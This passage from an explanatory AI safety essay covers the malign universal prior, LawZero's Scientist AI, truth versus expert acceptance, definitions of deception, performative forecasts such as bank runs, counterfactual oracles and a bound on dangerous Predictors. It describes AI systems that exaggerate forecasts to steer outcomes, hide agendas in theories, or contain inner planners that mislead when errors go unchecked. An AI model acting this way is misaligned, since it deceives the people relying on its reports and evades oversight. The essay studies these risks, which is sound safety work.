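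Some very short programs simulate entire universes, just as the Game of Life's three rules produce complicated objects. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realise that people elsewhere make important decisions using the Solomonoff prior. They could then arrange for part of their universe to spell out the data those people have seen so far, followed by a false continuation that serves their own ends. The program has to specify only the laws of the universe and where to read the output, because the beings evolve by themselves. Both this program and the honest explanation fit everything observed before the deception begins, so the prior favours the program if it is shorter.

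Even people who study such priors disagree about this argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that the argument never made sense to its writer. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth recalls objecting that if an ideal reasoner takes seriously that simulators may be manipulating its data, perhaps we should too, in which case there is no attack. He has since partly changed his mind.

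In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits would make the theory 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. This argument works against a theory such as "the drug behaves as A describes until next March, and then the forecasts become false", which needs extra bits to specify both the date and the change. It doesn't answer Christiano's case, in which a short program produces the agents, so they need no extra bits.

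Their other reply is more relevant to that case. The network has limited computing power, so a theory that requires it to work out an agent's long-term plans would make its predictions worse elsewhere and lower the theory's likelihood. Simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would take far too much computation. The tendency to undervalue theories that need a lot of computation can count against a true explanation, but here it is protective. This protection might weaken as computing power grows, and they say the threat needs more research.

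Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. If a hypothesis that models such an agent came to dominate, they expect that people would find it by asking for explanations, and that the Predictor would forecast the harm the agent would cause. Asking for explanations works only if the Explainer mentions the agent.

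An improbable theory barely changes an average over theories, but it can still be sampled. Suppose an ordinary theory puts the probability of harm at 0.6, and a theory with a hidden agenda, 1,024 times less probable, puts it at 0.01. The Predictor's answer, their weighted average, is 0.599. But a system that shows people one sampled theory would show them the false one in full about once in every 1,025 requests.

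### Letting people judge the prior

Christiano later suggested basing the prior on people's judgments instead of on length. This is imitative generalisation, which he and his co-authors also considered for the SmartVault. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, has described a simplified form in which people receive a set of notes, *z*. The software scores each possible *z* by multiplying how plausible people find it by how probable the observed data are according to people who have read it, then chooses the notes with the highest score. Asking people every time would take too long, so networks learn to imitate both judgments. The system then predicts what someone with the best notes would conclude about a new drug.

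Scientist AI also multiplies a prior by a likelihood, but it takes neither from human judgment. If people set the prior, they could immediately reject a theory about forgers in another universe. Human judgment also requires the notes to be usable, because they score well only if readers can predict the data from them. A length prior doesn't require this, and the compact theories it favours can be unreadable.

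The drawback is that a theory's persuasiveness affects its score again. People often judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details, although it can't be. If that led them to find "a breakdown product injures the liver, reversibly" more plausible than the same theory without "reversibly", the search would choose the more reassuring version, because the data don't distinguish the two. The length prior makes that version 4,096 times less probable than the shorter one.

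The data limit how much persuasion can matter. Suppose people find a theory 100 times as plausible as its rival, but it makes each of 500 observations 1% less probable than the rival does. Its likelihood is then about 150 times lower, so the rival ends up more probable. Persuasion can still decide between theories that fit about equally well, or when there are few observations. Under pure approval training, a poor fit lowers a theory's score only if the raters notice it.

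Imitative generalisation also ties the explanation to the prediction more closely than Scientist AI does. Its predictions come from people, or imitations of people, who use the notes, so the answers depend on the notes. Scientist AI's Predictor can answer directly, and an explanation requested afterwards may have played no part in that answer. Averaging over the Explainer's statements makes the answer depend on them, but takes more computing.

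Both methods still require judgment once theories become long. Notes that captured everything a large network had learned could be too long for anyone to read. People would then need AI assistants to tell them whether a change made the notes more or less plausible, and would have to decide whether to trust what the assistants wrote.

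## Scientist AI: whether "X is true" comes to mean "people accept X"

A system that ignores readers' tastes can still mislead them if they misunderstand what its statements mean. Suppose the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that assigns probabilities, gives 0.95 to "this drug is safe for the liver". A toxicologist takes this as the probability that the drug is safe. But the network may have learned from millions of papers to use such sentences to mean that toxicologists accept the claim. In that case, 0.95 is a good estimate of the probability that they accept it, rather than the probability that it is true. The network would then be a theory-writing version of the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues' reporter that says what people would believe.

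The risk arises because nearly everything in the training data is something a person said. LawZero's defence starts with how software would label that data.

### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues call the labelling epistemic contextualization. Before training, software would turn every source into two kinds of records. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. A factual observation records a measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. The software would write factual observations in a distinct form called factual syntax, and would treat a record as a communication act unless it was clearly a factual observation.

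For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The software would store only the fact that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The method also works for text that is neither true nor false, so "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". Philosophers can accept a record that someone said "torture is wrong" whether or not they think moral claims can be true.

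Factual syntax can also state hypotheses. "The drug blocks a liver enzyme" may be a latent variable whose probability the Predictor estimates. People can therefore ask both how likely a toxicologist is to make a given claim and how likely the claim is to be true. Bengio argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) that ordinary language models can answer only the first question.

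The labels separate "X is true" from "people accept X" only if the software never uses factual syntax for claims that are merely accepted, and LawZero's descriptions differ on this. In the 2026 paper, written scientific theories count as communication acts, so the current consensus has to compete with other hypotheses. However, LawZero's introduction for general readers lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The claim is true, but it is a conclusion from many studies, not a measurement. If the software accepts such conclusions as factual because experts agree on them, the network learns to associate "true" with agreement.

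The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a rough first version could use statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio endorsed a rough first version but didn't comment on that detail. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, but errors that are included because everyone believes them all push the network towards treating "X is true" as "people accept X".

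### The truth of a claim as a possible cause

Many fields have hardly any factual observations, so the network would get little practice with factual syntax there. To address this, the designers add a rule for the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements. Whenever the data contain "source S said X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. It can add others, such as S's motives or culture. The Predictor then estimates how probable X is, and how likely S would have been to say X if it were true and if it were false. Training adjusts these estimates so that together they account for the data.

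The system doesn't have to believe what it reads. Even if many people said that the Earth was flat, the best explanation could be that they belonged to a group with shared false beliefs, because a flat Earth conflicts with so much other evidence. But although the rule requires a variable named "X is true", it doesn't determine what that variable means inside the network, and for most claims nobody can supply the variable's correct value.

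### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in most of the ulcer patients they examined. In later trials, ulcers returned much less often after antibiotics cleared the infection. The consensus took about a decade to change.

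Let X be the claim that stress and excess acid, rather than an infection, cause most stomach ulcers. The network's variable for "X is true" could represent whether X is actually true, as intended, or whether experts of the time accept X. The same records provide very different evidence about X's truth than about its acceptance.

| Record | Bearing on whether X is true | Bearing on whether experts accept X |
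|---|---|---|
| Textbooks of the 1970s state X | Some evidence for it | Nearly conclusive |
| Magazines tell ulcer patients to relax | Little beyond the textbooks | A little more evidence for it |
| Drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers | Evidence for it | None directly |
| Most ulcer patients carry the bacterium | Evidence against it | None until experts react |
| Ulcers return less often after antibiotics | Strong evidence against it | None until experts react |
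| Textbooks of the 2000s blame the bacterium | Evidence against it | Experts no longer accept X |

If X is a claim about what causes ulcers, doctors' acceptance of X explains what they wrote and prescribed, but not what happened in patients' stomachs, which depended on the true cause. Measurements of patients can therefore be used to distinguish "X is true" from "people accept X". Dates also help, because experts can accept X in 1975 and reject it in 2005, even though whether X is true did not change.

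The answers can be far apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X starts with a probability of 0.5, and that experts come to accept such a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Once the system has established that experts accept X, the probability that X is true is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Another thousand textbooks would hardly change this probability, because they repeat the same consensus.

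Then a trial finds that antibiotics stop ulcers from returning. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.02 if X is true and 0.6 if X is false. The odds go from 3 to 1 in favour of X to 10 to 1 against, so the probability of X is now 0.09. Most experts haven't changed their minds yet, so the probability that they accept X remains close to 1. A system that uses "X is true" in the intended sense reports 0.75 before the trial and 0.09 afterwards, while one that has confused truth with acceptance reports nearly 1 both times.

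Before the trial, even the first system gives a false theory a probability of 0.75. That answer is honest, and better labels would not have corrected it, because the decisive evidence didn't exist yet. Critics of Scientist AI object that a system that only reads can't infer causes from correlations alone. The ulcer case partly supports them, because someone had to give patients antibiotics to produce that evidence. But the system can learn from other people's experiments if the data include the results. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor could estimate which new experiment would best distinguish two theories.

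### LawZero's case for the intended meaning

One of Bengio and colleagues' arguments is that facts compress the data. A single fact, such as "compound C has property P", can account for statements by many people in unrelated settings. A model without that fact has to explain each statement separately, so it is longer or fits the data less well, which lowers its posterior probability. Facts also constrain each other in a way that acts of communication don't. If two doctors contradict each other, at most one can be right, but the records of what they said can both be true.

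The other argument, semantic anchoring, is that the meaning of "X is true" has to fit all the evidence related to X, including paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, contradictions and measurements. People use the same words to assert X as the hypothesis uses to state it, so the simplest solution is for the network to learn one meaning for both. A hidden meaning for the hypothesis would take extra description to specify, and would usually fit the related evidence worse.

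These are good arguments against a bizarre meaning, but they are weaker against "experts accept X". The compression argument compares facts with acts of communication, and acceptance is not an act of communication. What doctors believe about ulcers is a fact about the world, and Bengio counts people's thoughts and intentions among the real properties that good explanations use. This one fact explains what a thousand textbooks say about ulcers, and more directly than the true cause does. A good model of medicine would contain both the true cause and doctors' belief about it, so compression alone doesn't determine which of them "X is true" will refer to in the network.

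Acceptance also satisfies much of what anchoring requires. Doctors who accept X also accept it in French or in different words, and they rarely accept its direct opposite. But acceptance fails on measurements, on distant consequences that nobody has worked out, and on facts about which people have no opinion. Bengio considers computer programs the most important source of hard facts, and people usually have no view about an arbitrary program's output until someone runs it. A network that always treated "true" as "accepted" would do badly on records of such outputs.

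The network could still learn a mixed meaning, such as "true" for maths and code but "accepted" for medicine. It would need a rule for switching between them, which would lengthen its description, but the rule might be short. It could also learn "what people would accept after the usual checks". Every correctly labelled factual observation has passed such checks, so this meaning agrees with the truth on all of them. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem relies on the same kind of agreement.

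LawZero's best answer is that the two meanings explain different things. Whether people would accept a claim after checking it has no effect on a patient's stomach, so it is a poor explanation of what doctors measure there. How strongly this difference would influence a real network is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume both of their premises: that factual causes usually play a central role in the most probable models, and that a network with enough data and computing power will learn the intended meanings. They also acknowledge that a network can be good at language without its latent variables referring to what their names suggest.

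### Fields in which nearly all the data are things people said

Bengio says that for most topics people care about, including psychology, history and what other people want, the data consist almost entirely of communication acts, which often contradict each other. In the ulcer example, the table would then contain no measurements, and the answer would depend on how reliable the system estimates experts to be. With the earlier numbers, experts' acceptance raised the probability of X to 0.75. If the system estimated that experts accept false claims of this kind only 1% of the time, it would give X a probability of 0.99, and truth and acceptance would be practically indistinguishable. Without independent evidence about the field, it would be hard to tell which estimate of reliability was right.

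Measurements are also less helpful in social fields, because people's acceptance of a claim often affects what happens. If enough depositors believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A variable that means "people believe the bank is failing" would predict the withdrawals very well.

Wiblin told Bengio that he could imagine habits the system learned from the hard sciences either carrying over to psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the system would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what he wants when evidence is poor. He added that the verified facts don't need to be about psychology, because their main purpose is to teach the network the difference between describing the world and reporting what someone said. Hypotheses about people, he said, would also have to be consistent with everything else the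 system believed.

This reply covers only a network whose confidence reflects how little evidence it has. A network that had learned the mixed meaning could be very confident, because it would have plenty of evidence about what people accept. Bengio and colleagues address this with a condition they call semantic coverage, under which the network must not confidently exclude the intended meaning unless the data justify it. Any remaining doubt about meaning should appear as uncertainty in the answer. Suppose that after the antibiotic trial, the network assigns equal probability to both meanings of "X is true". It would average the answers under the two meanings, 0.09 and nearly 1, and report about 0.55, which is uninformative but not confidently wrong.

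Semantic coverage also addresses the objection that natural language is too ambiguous for precise queries, since an ambiguous query should get an uncertain answer. However, the second of the paper's two assumptions is that the trained network has semantic coverage, so the condition will not reassure anyone who doubts that assumption.

The hardest errors to avoid are probably those that nearly everyone shares. When Bengio said that language models would repeat a falsehood if they saw it often enough, Wiblin pointed out that they generally reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they do reproduce biases common in the population. He expects Scientist AI to be less susceptible because it looks for explanations that fit all its evidence. This should help it reject the idea of a flat Earth, which few people believe and much evidence contradicts. It will help less if almost every source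 makes the same mistake and few records contradict it.

### Proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the two assumptions on any system that developers build:

- Compare questions that differ only in syntax, such as whether stress causes ulcers and whether a doctor would say so.
- Rephrase or translate a statement and check that its probability stays the same.
- Check that the probabilities respect contradictions and logical consequences.
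- Use factual syntax for kinds of statements that appeared in training mostly as things people said.
- Read samples from the Explainer to see what kinds of causes it proposes.

Comparing the two syntaxes could reveal that the model always gives a claim and a report of that claim the same probability, and so doesn't distinguish the two at all. Paraphrases and translations are less useful for detecting whether the model confuses truth with acceptance, because experts who accept a claim accept it in any wording.

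A more direct test would use claims that experts once accepted and later rejected. Developers could train a system on records from before the ulcer trials, ask it about X, and then ask again with the trial results added as a condition. The probability of "X is true" should fall sharply, while the probability of "most experts currently accept X" should barely change. Such tests can use only mistakes that somebody has since corrected, so they would provide only indirect evidence about mistakes that everyone still makes, where confusing truth with acceptance would do the most damage.

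In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk for AI safety researchers, Bengio (2025) said this part of the programme could prove difficult. He had arguments that the meanings of latent variables wouldn't drift during training, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking them against the meanings that a normal language model would assign. This could reveal a strange private meaning, but it is less likely to reveal a confusion between truth and acceptance, because the normal model also learned mostly from what people say.

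### Withholding knowledge without lying

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hard partly because nobody knows which part of a network represents the diamond. Scientist AI's latent variables, by contrast, have names in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to understand new statements from their words and how those words combine, as language models already do. People could then ask about a hypothesis in factual syntax without first finding where the activations represent it.

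In his talk, Bengio claimed that such a system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. He asked the audience to imagine a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and learns from statements whose truth is certain, such as proven theorems. At worst, it would learn to answer "true" or "false" only when people could have reached the same conclusion, and "unknown" otherwise. An "unknown" would then reveal nothing about what the network had worked out, but people could trust the other two answers. He considers this enough for safety, because people can refuse to take an action unless the system is confident that the action is harmless.

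Few important questions can be answered with certainty, so Bengio would restate claims about them as probabilities. "The drug will harm patients" becomes "given the evidence, the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95". The second statement is definitely true or false, and a system with enough computing power could work out which.

Bengio and colleagues make the claim more precise in their 2026 paper. With a tolerance of 0.1, the system fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that, as training continues, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask, provided that the network converges to the posterior on those questions. Individual answers can still be overconfident after any finite amount of training. Because answers are judged against the posterior rather than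 the facts, a system that meets this standard is honest but not necessarily truthful.

The promise not to lie also depends on the labels being correct. Suppose developers had built such a system in 1975 and their software had written textbook medicine in factual syntax. The training data would have contained "stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers" as a fact, and the system could have repeated it with great confidence.

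The network might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words, which is why Bengio and colleagues consider ELK only partly solved. In principle, part of the network could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues again reply that errors coordinated enough to cause serious harm would be rare.

They illustrate this with a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To cause the harm they describe, it would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. Suppose one in 100 comparable networks would make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent. Then only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues note that this figure is only illustrative and that their safety theorem doesn't assume independence.

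A shift in meaning would cause mistakes that are far from independent. Suppose clinicians wrongly believe that a certain kind of conversation is harmless. A network that uses "harmless" to mean "accepted as harmless" could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one confusion. Bengio and colleagues agree that a systematic shift towards harm would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with paraphrases, logical consequences and contradictions. "Accepted as harmless" conflicts with these less than most wrong meanings would, so their argument is weaker for this misreading than for a more unusual one.

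## Forecasts that mislead although the forecaster has no goal

Even if the Predictor's statements mean what they appear to mean and the system wants nothing, people who read its answers can end up with false beliefs. Some forecasts also change the events they describe, so a forecast that causes a bank to fail may score better than one that does not affect the bank. Whether such a system can deceive anyone depends on the definition of deception, which differs among philosophers, AI researchers and biologists.

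### Definitions of deception

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers also count causing a false belief by accident as deception. In one example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but didn't deceive him.

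A person can deceive someone by saying only true things. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

An AI system's intentions and beliefs are hard to determine, so Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it as requiring that the target believe something false and that the deceiver not act as though it were true. Under this definition, a system believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would act differently after observing that the claim is false. Researchers can test whether a system believes a claim by changing its inputs.

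*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the matching test for intent. A system intends an outcome if it would accept a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, a defender who is usually strong stands his ground even when he is weak, and as a result his opponent never attacks. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the defender would retreat when weak, so he intends his bluff to prevent an attack.

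These tests are harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Biologists use the word "deception" for animals that may have no idea what others believe. Females of some firefly species copy the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines misinformation as a signal that lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state of affairs or raises the probability they assign to a false one. He calls it deception if the sender produces it systematically and it benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

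For a neural network, the closest thing to a benefit is a better training score. If that counts as a benefit, a model that learned to write false explanations because raters believed them is deceptive, whether or not it intends to deceive. The table applies the definitions to a system trained only to predict a fixed set of records.

| Case | Traditional definition | Ward and colleagues | Skyrms |
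|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast: a 5% risk for a drug that turns out to harm the liver | No, it reported its best estimate | No, it acts on the same estimate | Misinformation, but the system gains nothing from it |
| True but selective explanation: it mentions a gene that protects some patients and omits a dangerous breakdown product | Only if it left out the product to create a false belief | Only if it would mention the product once the false belief was guaranteed | Only if training favours the omission because it misleads readers |
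| Imitated falsehood: it repeats from old textbooks that stress causes ulcers | No, it has no aim concerning the reader | No, it would write the same whatever the reader believed | Misinformation, but the score depends on matching the textbooks |

The imitated falsehood is the least clear case. A model might repeat the textbook claim about ulcers and yet treat them as an infection when it recommends drugs. It would then be stating something it doesn't believe, but without intending to change anyone's mind. The original writer may have intended to. For example, a model that imitates a manufacturer's advertising can pass on a deception that benefits the manufacturer but not the model.

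A system without goals can deceive people under Skyrms's definition if its score depends on how they react, but not under the two definitions that require intent. Training a system on people's approval creates this dependence, and training a forecaster on whether its published forecasts come true can also create it.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the risk that a bank will fail. If the published risk is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 10%. Otherwise, many withdraw their money and the true risk is 90%. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would therefore be correct once published, and each would have an average logarithmic penalty of 0.325.

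If a run would bring the bank down 99% of the time instead of 90%, announcing 99% has an average penalty of only 0.056, compared with 0.325 for announcing 10%, because the score rewards predictable outcomes. If training scores the system on what happens after publication, it favours the announcement that destroys the bank, even though nobody gave the system a preference about banks.

The 99% forecast is honest and accurate, so depositors who believe it are right about the risk. But they may well be wrong about the cause, since they could conclude that the bank was already in trouble even though a forecast of 10% would have kept it safe. Reading the system's activations wouldn't reveal a lie, because the written forecast matches the system's internal estimate. If the newspaper printed a probe's reading instead of the written forecast, depositors could react in the same way.

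Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Most work on scoring forecasts assumes that this doesn't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy states this assumption explicitly.

### Scoring rules for performative forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. The logarithmic penalty is proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the report can affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. In the bank example,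 10% and 99% are both fixed points.

They also describe a bank whose depositors react gradually. If the published risk is *p*, the true risk is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, but under the logarithmic penalty the forecaster scores best by announcing about 97%, which produces a true risk of about 94%. The average penalty is then 0.252, compared with 0.325 for honestly announcing 10% or 90%. The exaggeration makes more depositors withdraw, and the forecaster gains more from the extra certainty than it loses by being slightly wrong.

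This forecast comes close to deception even under the behavioural definition. The forecaster announces a 97% risk although its own estimate is 94%. If the true risk were 94% whatever it announced, it would score best by announcing 94%, so by the test for intent it exaggerates in order to increase withdrawals. A system that has learned to optimise this score therefore behaves as though it had a goal. Here, unlike in the first bank example, a probe that read the system's estimate could reveal that it differs from the announced figure.

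Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which any misreport lowers the expected score when forecasts have no influence. For each such rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast and a dishonest one that scores better. This can happen even if changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the true risk by less than one point. If the forecast's influence is smooth and varies randomly from case to case, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0.

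With two outcomes, such as failure and survival, developers can design a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like, provided they know a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. But the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. If a one-point change in the forecast can change the true risk by up to one point, and developers allow an error of 0.01, the rule in the proof penalizes a small misreport about 130,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. A system trained on it might therefore forecast badly near 50%. When several forecasts would be honest, the rule also still gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

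In toy simulations with five outcomes and a simpler form of influence, the best forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, which suggests that the errors need not be negligible. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found that a simple class of rules avoids manipulation in a model with audits, but the model covers only two outcomes and particular forms of influence.

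Another solution is to change how training uses the score. Developers can treat people's reaction as fixed while they adjust the forecast, then update the reaction and repeat. In the first bank example, if the system starts with a forecast of 30%, the true risk is 10%, so the forecast moves to 10% and stays there. If it starts at 70%, it moves to 99% and stays there. Both final forecasts match the true risk once people have reacted to them, and the system never chooses between them to improve its score, but the bank's survival then depends on an arbitrary starting value.

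### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the reward for influencing readers. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally and at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*

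where *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper score. If people see the answer, the oracle gets nothing whatever they do with it. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, so they call the design a counterfactual oracle.

They trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the company earned a fixed amount. If the forecast was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

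This remaining error can matter a lot. Suppose 60% of banks in a given position would fail without a forecast. The oracle reports 60%, the newspaper prints it, and the risk rises to 99%. The oracle had no incentive to cause a bank run, but its answer caused one and is now wrong. The design works better for warnings that people can act on. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a forecast of a future danger should ideally become false because people prevent it, and a counterfactual oracle is not penalized when they do.

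Someone must also be able to check the hidden answers. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works learns to give useful answers only if doctors try the treatment during an erasure. The method is therefore hard to use for explanations, which no automatic system can check.

### LawZero's separation of predicting from choosing

Bengio and colleagues ban training signals that depend on what happens after release, which keeps readers' reactions out of the score without hiding answers. They call training that follows this rule consequence-invariant. The ban covers the penalty, how training updates the weights, and the choice of which saved copy to keep. For example, developers couldn't keep the copy whose published bank forecasts had come true most often.

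The formal definition uses a relabelling that swaps some possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. For example, it might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the relabelled Predictors exactly as it treated the originals. A score that rewarded a Predictor for making heads come up would not meet this definition, because after the swap it would have to reward making tails come up.

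Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds that depend on the published forecast. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't steer the point to +5 from every starting position, because any pull towards +5 must be mirrored by one towards −5. It can still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist, and there is no obvious symmetry between a bank's failure and its survival. How the formal definition relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences is still an open question.

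The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. If another forecaster gives a bank a 99% risk of failure, that is evidence that the bank was already weak, but the system's own decision to publish 99% is not. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a released forecast as an intervention, which can change the probabilities of later events but not beliefs about the past. The software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, can then have the Predictor forecast what would happen after each possible announcement.

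| Possible announcement | Predictor's estimate if the newspaper prints it | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | No |
| 70% | 99% | No |
| 99% | 99% | Yes |

The scaffold chooses between the two self-consistent forecasts by explicit rules, such as picking the one with the lower predicted risk of a specified harm. Under that rule, it would publish 10% here. The choice still depends on consequences, but it is made in code that people can audit, and the Predictor has no stake in it.

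Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists, because publishing any forecast would make it wrong. Suppose regulators rescue every bank whose published risk of failure is at least 50%, which lowers its actual risk to 10%. They ignore the other banks, which then fail 90% of the time. Any published forecast is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error or withhold the answer.

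This arrangement removes the reward for causing a run, but a depositor who sees 10% still doesn't learn that 99% would have been equally correct. If the people who wrote the rules want depositors to conclude that the bank is safe whatever anyone announces, the forecast is a palter, and those people are the deceivers. Publishing both numbers would be more candid but might start a run.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

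A Predictor could cause harmful outcomes even without being rewarded for them. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if letting the system release answers, subject to its safety check, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. The log-odds of a harm with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so raising the risk of a bank failure from 10% to 99% increases them by about 6.8.

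Their Theorem 5.26 applies at every step of training:

probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

Both factors refer to loss bands, which are groups of possible Predictors with nearly the same training penalty. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is an upper bound on how many times training can multiply that fraction within any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

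Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither is directly computable in practice. The proof is short assuming *C*<sub>bad</sub> exists, so the main dispute is over how large the two factors are. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is tiny by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim.

The argument for a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the mental-health chatbot, and they restrict the argument to harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. It may not cover a bank run, because one printed number can start it. If a Predictor wrongly judged the 99% announcement harmless, that single mistake could let the announcement through.

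They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated errors caused by a lack of data or computing power. The wrong liver forecast in the earlier table is such an error, as are many of the ordinary mistakes by which a system might mislead people. The theorem therefore covers steering towards harm and does not limit how often readers come to believe something false.

It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. And the bound is useful only if the safety check would work well enough with a perfect Predictor, which developers have to verify separately. Even if each answer is acceptable, the combined risk may not be. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of some harm by 0.05 and the effects accumulated, the risk would rise from 1% to 60%.

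### A goal-directed process inside the Predictor

Critics can object that training on prediction alone might still produce a part of the network that pursues a goal. Predicting people well requires working out how they plan, and a network that contains machinery for planning might start to use it to pursue its own goals. That part of the network could forecast accurately whenever errors would count against it and mislead people when it had something to gain. That would be deception under any of the definitions, even though nobody had rewarded the network for it.

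Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner process would need the same rare pattern of coordinated mistakes, and no training signal would lead to that pattern. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

The reply is convincing for errors that arise independently, but a single goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors, and so could a single shift in the meaning of "harmless". Whether training favours such Predictors then matters more than how rare they are among random networks. If planning machinery helps a network predict, and networks with such machinery are more likely to develop goals, training could make dangerous Predictors much more common without rewarding harm. In the theorem, this would appear as a large *C*<sub>bad</sub>.

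Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations could exist, but expect them to be weak. They suggest comparing Predictors with similar penalties and checking whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the weight updates, predicts which ones behave dangerously on a substitute task. A strong correlation would count against their argument. They also offer a weaker result that doesn't require *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small. With unlimited computing power, the whole system would become as safe as the exact posterior would make it, but real training stops before reaching that point.

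## Truth probes: reading belief from activations without asking the model

The SmartVault's reporter and ordinary probes both learn from human labels, so they can also learn human mistakes. A probe trained without labels would have no human answers to imitate. Researchers proposed such a method in 2022, and its record since then is a good test of whether reading activations avoids the human-simulator problem when nobody is trying to fool the reader.

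### Contrast-consistent search

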